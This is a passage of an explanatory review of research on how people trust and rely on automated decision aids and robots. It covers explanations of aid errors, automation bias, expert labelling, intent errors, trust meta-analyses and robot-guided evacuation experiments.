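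Seeing every decision can also give a false impression of how often the aid is wrong. Suppose a student is right on 80 per cent of slides, the aid is right on 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. Over 200 slides, they will disagree about 52 times, and the aid will be wrong in about 16 of those cases. Without feedback, a student who trusts their own judgement will count all 52 as the aid's errors and think it wrong on more than a quarter of the slides, when it is wrong on a tenth.

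Feedback after each slide would correct this mistake, and a final total would at least give students evidence against it. But students see the total only after they have spent 200 slides forming an opinion, and a number is less memorable than the aid's blunders. The students who turned down a far better aid in the earlier experiments had seen both its decisions and the final scores.

### A reason for the errors

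In the third study, the researchers explained why the aid might err. The aid was supposed to look for human-like contrasts, which suggests possible reasons. For example, it could mistake the shading on a tree for a person, or miss a soldier whose uniform matched the bushes.

Dzindolet and colleagues found that knowing why the aid might err made students trust it and rely on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted". Reliance rose about as much for worse aids as for better ones.

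Students who had seen a reliable aid make errors trusted it too little, and an explanation raised their trust closer to the right level. With the less reliable aids, the same increase moved students' trust further from the right level. On Lee and See's graph, the explanation would move the whole line upwards without making it steeper, so resolution would stay the same.

An equal rise in reliance on a better aid and a worse one can do more harm than good. Suppose students make 40 errors in 200 on their own, while the better aid makes 20 and the worse one 80. If an explanation persuades 20 more students in every 100 to use their aid's answers instead of their own, each of those students makes 20 fewer errors with the better aid but 40 more with the worse one.

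| | Better aid | Worse aid |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the aid | 20 | 80 |
| Errors by a student alone | 40 | 40 |
| Change for each student who switches to the aid | 20 fewer | 40 more |
| Change per 100 students | 400 fewer | 800 more |

If the two aids are equally common, the explanation causes twice as many errors as it prevents. It reduces errors overall only if the better aid is more than twice as common as the worse one. The numbers are invented, but they show that someone deciding whether to give users such an explanation first needs to know how good the aid is.

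Comparing better and worse aids also resembles the test Jacovi and colleagues propose for warranted trust. Reliance increased with the explanation by about the same amount for both, so the quality of the aid cannot have caused the increase.

The explanation might not have helped students tell good aids from bad because shadows could cause errors both in a program that is wrong on 10 per cent of slides and in one that is wrong on 40 per cent. A student who learns that shadows cause the errors still does not know how often the program errs. The student would also need to know how many of the slides contain misleading shadows and how often the program classifies those slides correctly.

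The students also could not easily use the explanation to decide which answers to accept. They saw the photograph for only three quarters of a second, and would then have had to remember whether there was a suspicious shadow where the program might have detected a soldier. People who could study the photograph might have done better with the same explanation.

One experiment in the review by Mueller and colleagues suggests that information about individual cases can help. In 2011, Todd Kulesza, Margaret Burnett and colleagues had 48 university students check a program that sorted 200 messages by topic, such as cars or religion. Its developers had trained it to be right 85 per cent of the time. Students found significantly more of the program's mistakes when a chart showed its confidence about each message. The experiment differs from the soldier task in more than the kind of information,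 because these students could read the messages and were asked to look for mistakes.

In the 2003 study, students who learned why the aid might fail relied on it more. They learned a general reason for the errors, in a task that gave them little chance to apply it, so the finding does not support the broader claim that informing people about errors misleads them. Within those limits, it seriously challenges the expectation that explaining a machine's weaknesses will make users more careful.

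### What the trust ratings can show

The researchers concluded that trust is an important factor in decisions to rely on automation. In their results, trust and reliance both fell after errors and rose when an explanation was given. In Mueller and colleagues' summary, trust predicts reliance, and both depend on whether someone can explain the system's errors well.

But the explanation may have affected trust and reliance separately. A student who reads why the program makes errors may think better of it, and may also take the explanation as a hint that the researchers want people to use it. Trust and reliance would then rise together even if neither influenced the other. In one of the coupon experiments, fewer than a quarter of the students mentioned trust when they explained why they had rejected the aid, which is some reason for caution about concluding that trust influenced reliance.

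Two measurements taken 200 trials apart also cannot show whether trust collapsed at the first obvious error or declined gradually, or whether it had already begun to recover.

Dzindolet and colleagues called for valid and reliable self-report measures of trust in automation, and for research on how individuals differ in their reliance. The lack of both affects how much we can conclude from their trust ratings. An average could hide some students who were unmoved by the explanation and others who were greatly reassured, and a designer would want to know about both groups.

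### From students to soldiers

All these participants were students, and nearly all the evidence comes from Cameron University. A trained observer who is wrong on only 5 per cent of slides should usually keep to their own judgement, even with an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, so choices that count as disuse in the students might be right for an expert.

The stakes were also very low. A student in the coupon experiments could win at most five dollars, and failing to detect a soldier harmed nobody. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the consequences and recommend research in more combat-like conditions.

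Dzindolet and colleagues argue that large rewards and penalties make people work harder and leave less to the machine, so disuse may be a bigger problem than misuse in combat. But they also predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in their experiments. Both could be true if people with more to lose also compare themselves with the aid more honestly, though the soldier-detection experiments do not test this.

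To support the worry about combat, they mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. The interviews are a useful reminder that people do reject machines when their lives are at stake. They do not establish disuse, though, because turning off a system that gives constant false alarms may be the right decision.

The task may be the most important limitation of these results. Students saw each still photograph only very briefly and had only two possible answers. A soldier with a gunsight can often keep looking, change position, ask over the radio or hold fire. With these options, knowing why a machine makes errors could be much more useful. A crew that knows hills can block a transponder's signal can check whether a hill is in the way and, if so, interpret a missing signal differently than it would on open ground.

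## Why knowing about an aid's errors does not ensure correct reliance

Explaining an aid's errors can change what users think of the aid, but reliance also depends on what they think of their own ability, how hard they are willing to work, and whether they act on their own best estimate. Dzindolet and colleagues combined these influences in their Framework of Automation Use two years before publishing the 2003 studies.

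### The Framework of Automation Use

The framework treats a person and an automated aid as a small team. Psychologists had traced the poor performance of many human groups to cognitive, social and motivational processes, and Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that the same processes lead people to misuse or disuse machines. They matched each process to a reason Mosier and Skitka had suggested for overreliance: people save mental effort, defer to the computer as an authority, and feel less responsible when they share the work.

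Automation bias is the cognitive process that can lead people to rely on an aid incorrectly even when they know it makes errors. Dzindolet and colleagues illustrate it with an American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a radio beacon ahead of them, and the flight computer displayed a list of matching beacons. The first was at Bogotá, far behind the aircraft. The crew chose it out of habit, and the aircraft began turning towards Bogotá and soon hit a mountain. A pilot who knows that the first entry may be wrong can still pick it out of habit, without stopping to apply that knowledge.

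The social process centres on perceived utility, which is the user's estimate of the aid's ability compared with their own:

perceived utility = estimated accuracy of the aid − estimated accuracy of oneself

According to the framework, people tend to rely on the aid when this figure is positive and on themselves when it is negative. Both estimates can be wrong, because people tend to overrate their own ability and, before they have seen a machine at work, the machine's ability too. Once errors have destroyed their high opinion of the machine, they still overrate themselves, which may explain why the same people can start with too much trust in the machine and end with too little.

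This comparison also implies that making an aid more reliable increases its use only if users come to think it is better than they are. Dzindolet and colleagues use this to explain why students relied no more on an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time than on one that was right 60 per cent of the time. But the researchers had told the students how accurate their aid was. If the students believed this, the explanation works only if most of them thought they were right either more than 90 per cent of the time or less than 60 per cent. Neither seems likely, and the small sample may be a better explanation.

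The motivational process concerns effort. Dzindolet and colleagues use the psychologist James Shepperd's theory that people work hard in a group if their effort seems necessary, if the group's success will bring a reward, and if the reward is worth the effort. In a 1982 experiment by Harkins and Petty, people in groups of nine thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone. The difference disappeared when the task was to think of uses for a detached doorknob, which was harder and made each person's ideas seem more necessary.

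Someone who thinks an aid is better than they are may stop trying. Tiredness, boredom and other tasks make it harder to keep up the effort, so an operator may know exactly why an aid fails and still not look for the failure.

The framework lists many influences without specifying their strength, so almost any result fits it. Higher rewards, for example, could reduce misuse or increase disuse, and Dzindolet and colleagues ask how high the stakes would have to be before misuse turns into disuse. The framework is more useful for showing what an explanation of the aid's errors leaves unchanged. The explanation may raise a user's estimate of the aid, but it does not correct the user's estimate of their own ability, break a habit or make checking less tiring.

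### Why one obvious mistake costs so much trust

The perfect automation schema is the expectation that a machine will be nearly perfect. Someone with this schema may take a single error as a sign that the machine is faulty, although even a good aid might make 20 errors in 200 slides. Errors that contradict an expectation are also easier to notice and remember.

Mistakes that the user would never have made seem to damage trust and reliance the most. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had participants look for targets with an aid that missed some of them, on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. Participants who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less on difficult ones, disagreed with it more and performed worse overall. In a second experiment, errors on easy trials had similar effects whether they were misses or false alarms.

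These participants rejected help on hard targets, where they most needed it. People can usually spot easy targets themselves, so an aid that misses only those can still be very useful on hard ones. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust lacked specificity, because the aid's failures on easy targets reduced their trust in it on hard ones.

The same reaction would often make sense with a human adviser, because a colleague who misses an obvious target will probably miss faint ones too. Suppose a user is 95 per cent sure that an adviser is good, and then sees one miss.

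| Type of target missed | How often a good adviser misses it | How often a poor adviser misses it | User's confidence that the adviser is good after one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1% | 5% | 28% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 90% |

Missing one easy target is enough to make the user think the adviser is probably poor, while missing a hard one barely matters. But this inference assumes that the adviser and the user find the same targets easy, which is often false when the adviser is a machine. A contrast detector could miss a soldier standing in the open if the uniform was as bright as the background. If a machine's misses were unrelated to how hard the targets were for people, missing an obvious target would be no worse a sign than missing an obscure one.

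An aid's failures affect people's trust more than its successes do. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, and received an aid's recommendation after giving their first answer. Their trust changed more after the aid failed than after it succeeded. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people supervising a system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and found that the aid's failures affected trust, complacency and automation bias more than its correct recommendations did.

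Users who lose more trust after an error than they gain after a correct answer are not necessarily biased. Suppose a user does not know whether an aid is wrong 10 per cent or 30 per cent of the time. An error is three times as likely from the worse aid, but a correct answer is only about 1.3 times as likely from the better one. The user should therefore need four or five correct answers to make up for one error. To show that users overreact to errors, researchers have to compare users' reactions with a calculation like this.

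A machine may also gain little trust by correcting someone else's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a university timetable with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser made a mistake and an AI assistant helped to correct it. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable, but the mistake still reduced people's trust in the adviser. The correction did not increase their trust in the assistant.

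### Calling an aid an expert

If expectations affect how people interpret an aid's output, then describing the aid differently should change their reliance even when the output stays the same. In 2009, Spain and Bliss tested this in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* with 41 undergraduates, who searched simulated radar images for an enemy target. Each image appeared for one second, and then an aid usually stated 75, 50 or 25 per cent confidence that a target was present.

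Some students used the "SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR", which the researchers described as highly advanced, with superior test scores. Others used the "CONTRAST DETECTOR", which they described as obsolete, with inferior scores. Both aids showed the same confidence figures, which were accurate. For example, targets were present in half the images for which an aid showed 50 per cent.

When the images were clear, the description made no significant difference. The table shows how often students reported a target when the images were poor.

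| Aid's stated confidence | Images containing a target, out of 24 | Targets reported with "expert" aid | Targets reported with "novice" aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| 50% | 12 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| 25% | 6 | 9.0 | 10.1 |

The differences at 75 and 50 per cent were statistically significant, though the one at 75 per cent only barely. At 50 per cent, students with the "expert" aid also reported a target in 68 per cent of the images without one, compared with 58 per cent for students with the "novice" aid. The increase in false alarms at 75 per cent, from 74 to 87 per cent, was not significant.

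The difference at 75 per cent is defensible, because a confident answer from a system with poor test scores deserves less weight. Reporting more than 18 targets is also reasonable when the image is hard to read and the odds favour a target. But a figure of 50 per cent is no reason to answer "yes" or "no", however good the system is. The students seem to have treated an expert's uncertainty as a sign that a target was there.

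The description of the aid affected people's answers mainly when the images gave them little information. This is worrying for high-risk work, because people are most likely to want an aid when they cannot see clearly. Telling them the aid is good may then lead them to act on output that contains no useful information.

### Knowing that an aid errs, why it errs and when it errs

Knowing about an aid's errors can mean knowing how often it errs, why it errs, or when it errs. Suppose an aid makes 20 errors on 200 slides, and a user working alone makes 40. Shadows fall across 40 of the slides, and the user alone gets 8 of those wrong. Someone truthfully tells the user that shadows can mislead the aid.

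| What the user does | Errors if the aid is wrong on 17 shadowed slides | Errors if the aid is wrong on 6 shadowed slides |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 40 | 40 |
| Always follows the aid | 20 | 20 |
| Follows the aid except in shadow | 11 | 22 |

A user who knows how often the aid errs can tell that always following it is better than working alone, but knowing that shadows can cause errors is not enough to decide whether to override it on shadowed slides. Overriding it on those slides would prevent nine errors in one case and add two in the other. To choose correctly, the user needs to know how often the aid is wrong on shadowed slides and be able to recognise those slides in time.

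In the third of the 2003 studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, the explanation may have increased students' reliance by giving them a reason to excuse the aid's errors. A student who sees the aid miss an obvious soldier may think that the program does not work. After learning that the program looks for human-like contrasts, the student can blame the miss on an unlucky background instead.

An explanation that excuses an aid's errors can increase reliance whether the aid is good or bad. In the following example, a student remembers the better aid making more errors than it did and underestimates how many they made themselves. The explanation then leads the student to excuse three-quarters of the errors they remember the aid making.

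| Errors in 200 slides | Better aid | Worse aid |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the aid | 20 | 80 |
| Remembered by the student | 48 | 88 |
| Still counted against the aid after the explanation | 12 | 22 |
| Made by the student alone | 40 | 40 |
| Student's estimate of their own errors | 30 | 30 |

The student underestimates both aids before the explanation and overestimates them afterwards. They then start relying on whichever aid they have, which halves their errors with the better aid and doubles them with the worse one. With either aid, the student still doesn't know which answers to doubt.

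Excusing an error makes sense only if its cause is unlikely to recur. If a loose cable caused a failure, there is little reason to expect more failures once the cable is fixed. But if the aid missed a soldier because his uniform matched the bushes, it will probably miss others in the same conditions. The 2003 studies did not measure whether students excused errors in this way, so this explanation is an inference from their results.

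A more specific warning may not be enough either. Ventura and colleagues told some participants in their skin-cancer study that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI system's prediction. After adjustment for differences between participants, such as their general willingness to trust AI, this warning had no clear effect on trust in the system as a whole. It did affect how participants rated individual predictions, compared with participants given the least information, but the two groups' calibration differed significantly on only three of six benchmarks for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy.

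Participants knew from the warning that the system had a weakness, but they had to guess which of their 15 photographs it affected. Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved as participants worked through the cases, though 15 cases may be too few for people to learn much.

In the 2003 studies, the explanation brought students closer to appropriate reliance on good aids that they had come to distrust, but it also encouraged overreliance. According to the 2003 paper's abstract, trust and reliance rose "even when the trust was unwarranted". At least one recent paper, by Kim and colleagues, cites this research as showing that feedback about a system's limitations and errors "enables more appropriate calibration" and helps users avoid both overreliance and disuse. The mistake about overreliance does not affect the results of their own experiment, but a designer who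 took the citation at face value might add an explanation to a poor aid and expect users to become more careful.

### Knowing which option is better and rejecting it

A user who knows exactly how an aid's performance compares with their own may still not act on that knowledge. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three mistakes. Operators may not realise they can choose between using the machine and doing the job by hand, may misjudge which is better, or may knowingly choose the worse one.

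In 2007, the same researchers focused on the last two, which they called appraisal errors and intent errors. A ship's officer who wrongly believes that the satellite receiver is more accurate than the radio-navigation set makes an appraisal error by using the receiver. An officer who knows that the radio set is more accurate but uses the receiver anyway makes an intent error. Information about accuracy can correct the first error but not the second, because the second officer already knows which device is more accurate.

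Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce compared people who received feedback on performance, with or without scenario training, with people who received neither.

| What participants received | Disuse |
|---|---|
| Neither feedback nor training | 84% |
| Feedback alone | 55% |
| Feedback and scenario training | 29% |

Feedback reduced disuse by 29 percentage points, but more than half of the decisions were still wrong. If participants understood and believed the feedback, most of the remaining disuse must have come from intent errors. Adding scenario training reduced disuse by another 26 points. These figures do not show whether the training improved people's judgement or just made them more willing to use machines. To find out, researchers would need to test whether trained people still rejected an aid that performed worse than they did.

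Feedback is sometimes less effective than this. In the coupon experiments, most students still rejected an aid they knew was far better. A sense of fairness may explain some of those choices.

Pride may also cause intent errors. In *Effects of Human–Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) examined what they call John Henry effects, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. They hypothesised that people who are more personally invested in their unaided performance will be less willing to use automation. If so, skilled professionals may be especially likely to make intent errors, since many have spent years learning to do the job themselves.

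A similar gap between belief and behaviour appeared in a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, which *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes. Information about an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### How well trust predicts reliance

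Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". Muir and Moray's early experiments on simulated plants found that trust and use were closely related, but later studies of other tasks have found weaker or more complicated relationships.

In Merritt, Sinha and colleagues' *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants screened X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They often underused both. Among those who did take advice, people who liked the machine more than the person came to rely more on the machine relative to the person during the task. Liking differs from trust, and an adviser's pleasant manner is weak evidence of how often it is right.

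*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no link between army aviators' trust in automation and their use of it. Seventeen aviators each completed four trials of about five minutes in a simulator, handling four tasks at once. They could hand any of the tasks to automation that was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The researchers measured the aviators' general willingness to trust automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each trial. Aviators more willing to trust automation in general also trusted this system more, but neither measure predicted how long they used it.

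The study had only 17 participants, so this result is weak evidence that no link exists. For a measure taken once per person, a study of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.63 or stronger, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, perhaps because five minutes was too short for them to notice the difference.

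In Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use it again when they saw it make a mistake. This fits the idea that trust influences reliance, but willingness is only a stated intention rather than actual reliance.

Perceived utility is one explanation for why the results differ so much. Suppose four operators expect an aid to be right 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time. If each expects to be right only 50 per cent of the time without it, all four should use the aid, and differences in their trust will not predict who uses it. If each expects to be right 75 per cent of the time without it, only the two who expect 80 and 90 per cent from the aid should use it, and trust will predict their choices perfectly.

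The link between trust and reliance therefore depends partly on people's self-confidence. Lee's model of the juice plant predicted operators' choices well partly because it included their self-confidence. The aviators had to handle four tasks at once, and some may have wanted help even from automation they did not trust much. A researcher who measures only trust in the machine could find a strong link in one task and none in another, even if people in both were comparing the machine with themselves in the same way.

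## How trust in robots differs from trust in decision aids

In most of the experiments described so far, people sat at a screen and received an answer they could use or ignore. A robot acts, either in the same space as the person or somewhere the person cannot go. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, note that robots, unlike most other automation, are also mobile and often have a human or animal form. They add that few if any studies had directly compared trust in robots with trust in other automation.

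One finding that needs adjusting for robots is that people compare the machine's ability with their own. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013), in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, point out that a soldier may always send a robot to deal with a bomb, however confident the soldier is of disarming it by hand. Suppose the robot succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts and the soldier in 95 per cent. If the robot's failure would destroy the robot and the soldier's failure would kill the soldier, it makes sense to send the robot first. Someone who relies on a robot for this reason may have little trust in its ability.

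Robots also fail in more ways than an aid that only gives advice. Ososky and colleagues cite a 2005 review of unmanned ground vehicles by Carlson and Murphy. The vehicles got stuck, lost power or lost contact with their operators, and ran for an average of only 6 to 20 hours between failures. If failures came at a constant rate, such a vehicle would have had a 51 to 82 per cent chance of completing a four-hour job without a failure.

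A person watching a robot may be able to step in before it finishes a mistake, but only if they can tell what it is doing. Pagliarani and colleagues call a movement predictable if someone who knows the robot's goal would expect it, and legible if it reveals the goal to someone who doesn't know it. They measure legibility at time τ as

P(actual goal | movement up to τ)

which is the probability an observer would give to the robot's actual goal after seeing the movement so far. Suppose a robot arm reaches towards two cups standing side by side. If it moves straight between them, an observer can only guess which cup it will take until the last moment. If it swings wide to the left, the observer may soon be 90 per cent sure, but the movement will look odd to someone who already knew the goal.

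### What the meta-analyses measured

Hancock and colleagues combined results from 10 papers that reported correlations with trust and 11 experiments that compared groups. The table shows the average correlations (r) and the average differences between groups in standard deviations (d).

| Factor | Correlation with trust (r) | Difference between groups (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 | 0.71 |
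| Robot, all factors | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Human | 0.09 | −0.02 |

A robot's performance includes its reliability and false alarms, while its other attributes include its form, personality and distance from the person. An effect size (d) of 0.71 means that the average person in the higher-trust group trusted the robot more than about 76 per cent of people in the other group did.

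The experimental averages for performance and for human factors come from only two studies each. The two human-factor studies had effects of +0.01 and −0.88, so their average of −0.02 must give nearly all the weight to the first. The correlations between performance and trust also varied so much that sampling error explains only a few per cent of the variation.

Hancock and colleagues meant to exclude studies of decision aids. But one of the two experiments on performance came from a dissertation with "multiple decision aids" in its title, and one of the correlational papers was a survey of pilots' opinions of cockpit automation. Because some of the data may come from studies of other machines, the results are weak evidence that trust in robots works like trust in those machines.

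These figures do not show whether trust is at the right level, since people could respond to a robot's performance and still trust it too much. But if attributes other than performance affect trust, it may be poorly calibrated. If two robots succeed equally often and people trust one more because of its shape, they trust at least one of them too much or too little on average. This doesn't apply to every attribute, since some, such as adaptability, may affect how well a robot works.

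Most of the studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire after an interaction. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not have to make themselves vulnerable to a robot and call the data "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the real world.

The 2021 update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, kept the three categories and found significant influences on trust in each, including human factors, so the weak result for human factors in 2011 probably reflected a shortage of studies. Pagliarani and colleagues interpret two decades of meta-analyses as showing that trust in robots increasingly depends on attributes such as form and personality rather than measured performance. In the 2011 figures, performance still had a larger effect than attributes did.

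### Expectations before the robot has done anything

In an experiment by Spain and Bliss, students relied more on an aid when the researchers described it as an expert. A robot's body can raise expectations without any description. Ososky and colleagues cite a study by Kiesler and Goetz in which a robot's appearance changed how reliable people thought it was. In another, by Sims and colleagues, people shown pictures of robots rated those with arms as more intelligent and more aggressive than those without.

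Speech has similar effects. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, people expected a robot that spoke Chinese to know more about Chinese landmarks than one that spoke English. This would be a sensible guess about a person, but a robot's language is a setting, so it is weak evidence of what else is in its memory.

People also see intentions in movement. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly all the viewers described it as a story about living beings. In later studies, people interpreted the motion of an automatic door as welcoming or reluctant, and all but one participant used emotional words to describe the movements of a robot vacuum cleaner.

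The difference between trust in a robot's intentions and trust in its ability matters for calibration. Ososky and colleagues explain that a person can have either without the other. A friendly-looking care robot may convince a patient that it means well, but its appearance is not evidence that it can lift the patient safely.

Pagliarani and colleagues describe further research on first impressions. Seeing fictional robots raises people's expectations of real ones, and cuteness makes a robot's face seem more trustworthy. In a recent caregiving study, one brief interaction with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. That trust may be misplaced, because a soft robot can still hit someone hard.

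A robot's failure can disappoint people more when they expected a lot from it, as with the students who expected an aid to be nearly perfect. Low expectations can also sustain themselves, as with the operators who avoided a pump controller they distrusted.

### A fire alarm and a robot that had already failed

Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in what seemed to be a real fire (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how they staged the emergency.

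The volunteers, most of them college students, did not know what the study was about. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. In the conference room, the volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.

While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway they had entered through with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had used to enter, which had exit signs.

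All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide people badly minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up studies, the researchers tested other kinds of failure. For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

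According to Robinette's count, reported in R&D World, 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Outside the main experiment, 11 of 16 followed the robot. Volunteers questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

The main result is striking, but the groups were small. Even if only 79 per cent of people would follow a robot after seeing it fail, a group of 13 would all follow it about one time in twenty. Because everyone in both groups followed the robot, their choices cannot show whether poor guidance reduced their trust.

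A later, larger study had a similar result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a more distant and less familiar exit. About 95 per cent of the 112 participants, who took part alone or in groups, followed the robot.

### Whether following the robot was a mistake

One objection is that participants in a university study may assume the researchers will not let them come to harm, even if the smoke surprises them. Someone who suspected the emergency was staged had little reason to disobey the robot, which was obviously part of the study. The surprise made such suspicions less likely but could not rule them out.

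This objection applies even more to experiments without smoke or alarms. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner argues that people in an emergency are often tense, confused and unlikely to consider how well a robot is performing. Researchers therefore cannot assume that calm volunteers will behave like evacuees. In 2021, Wagner knew of only one evacuation experiment outside his own research group that had used people and a physical robot. In that simulated evacuation, by Boukas and colleagues, only about 12 per cent of people followed the robot, so near-universal obedience may depend on the setting.

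Another objection is that the volunteers may have had good reasons to follow the robot. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 study, said that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". But it is reasonable to expect a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to know where the exits are, and it might have information about the fire that a person in a smoky hallway lacks. Georgia Tech notes that evacuees sometimes ignore nearby emergency exits and head for the entrance they know, so a robot that led people to another exit could save lives.

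Suppose a volunteer thinks the familiar route has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, given the smoke. After seeing the robot make a mistake, they lower their estimate of the chance that its exit is safe from 95 to 80 per cent. Their trust has fallen by 15 percentage points, but they should still follow the robot because they think its exit is more likely to be safe than the familiar route.

This defence does not work for the dark room, where volunteers could see that the robot was sending them in a poor direction. Some still followed it, and most did not take the safe way out. This is the study's best evidence of overtrust, although it comes from very few people.

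### Why people abandoned other robots

Robinette and two of the same colleagues, Howard and Wagner, obtained nearly the opposite result in an online study, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017). Participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes, and before each one they chose whether to have a robot guide. An efficient robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds, a second took a roundabout route of about 90 seconds, and a third went to a corner with no exit and stopped. The researchers created time pressure with either a bonus for a quick exit or a time limit for surviving the emergency.

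Self-reported trust dropped by 53 per cent when the robot performed poorly. Whether people said they trusted the robot correlated strongly (0.745) with whether they chose to use it. If half the participants had answered yes to each question, a correlation of this size would mean that about 87 per cent gave the same answer to both.

People did not always realise that a robot had failed. In pilot tests, some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others watched a robot bump repeatedly into a wall and did not understand that anything was wrong. The researchers left these robot behaviours out of the main experiments.

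Munjal Desai and colleagues studied people who could take control of a robot. According to Robinette and colleagues, this work mainly examined how the robot's reliability affected users' decisions to interrupt its autonomous operation. Pagliarani and colleagues also report that drops in reliability can reduce people's trust in a robot while they are using it. An operator who begins to doubt the robot can take over for a difficult stretch and then hand control back, but evacuees have no control over the robot and must choose between its directions and their own judgement.

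Several differences could explain why people gave up on the robot in the maze but not in the fire. Its failure in the first maze was direct evidence of how it would do in the second. Getting lost on the way to a conference room was weaker evidence of whether a robot knew the fire exits, so volunteers who still followed it may have been showing functional specificity. The maze program also asked participants whether they wanted a robot, while the volunteers in the fire found one already pointing the way.

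Robinette and colleagues suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. That may be true, but the experiments differ in too many ways to test it. Researchers would have to keep the building, the robot and its failures the same and vary only the apparent danger.

### How trust changes over repeated encounters

The maze experiments had only two rounds, so the best evidence on longer sequences comes from screen-based aids. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants each completed 40 trials, and their trust changed more after the aid failed than after it succeeded. A failure reduced trust further when the person's final answer was also wrong. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person had got the answer wrong without help.

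The study also describes a model that represents a person's trust at any moment with a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. In a simple version, expected trust is

T = s / (s + f)

where s and f are running totals of successes and failures, including starting values for the person's first impression. With s = 8 and f = 2, trust is 80 per cent. One success raises it to 82 per cent, and one failure lowers it to 73 per cent. The failure has the larger effect although both count equally, because it is more surprising.

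If each failure counts double, it lowers trust from 80 to 67 per cent, and the person needs eight successes to recover instead of four. The effect doesn't disappear with experience, and the table shows where trust eventually settles.

| Robot's success rate | Trust if failures count equally | Trust if failures count double |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 60% | 60% | 43% |

Settled trust is therefore not necessarily calibrated, and it can be slow to respond when the robot changes. After 900 successes and 100 failures, another failure lowers trust by only about a tenth of a percentage point, even if that failure is the first sign of a worn motor.

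People sometimes respond faster than the simple model predicts. Ososky and colleagues describe an experiment by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang in which a diagnostic aid's reliability dropped from 100 to 80 per cent. People who experienced the drop rated the aid less reliable than did people whose aid had been 80 per cent reliable throughout. The simple model predicts the opposite, because it leaves out the contrast between past and present performance.

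### A robot that leaves the agreed route

People can also lose trust in a robot that has made no error. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people, mostly university students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. They had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter delivery while counting coloured barrels that stood for possible bombs. The researchers told them that following the planned route was crucial because the plan had been coordinated with the pilot.

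On a training mission, the robot followed the plan and crossed a bridge. On the main mission, it turned off towards a riverbed that participants could not yet see. For half of them, the robot gave spoken updates on both missions and explained at the turn that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. It never spoke to the others.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points in the mission. Ratings fell when the silent robot left the route but stayed stable when the robot explained itself. Just after the turn, the gap between the two groups was 1.2 points. The updates made no significant difference to ratings on the training mission, so hearing a voice was probably not enough to raise trust. The updates also did not increase participants' reported workload or make participants worse at counting barrels.

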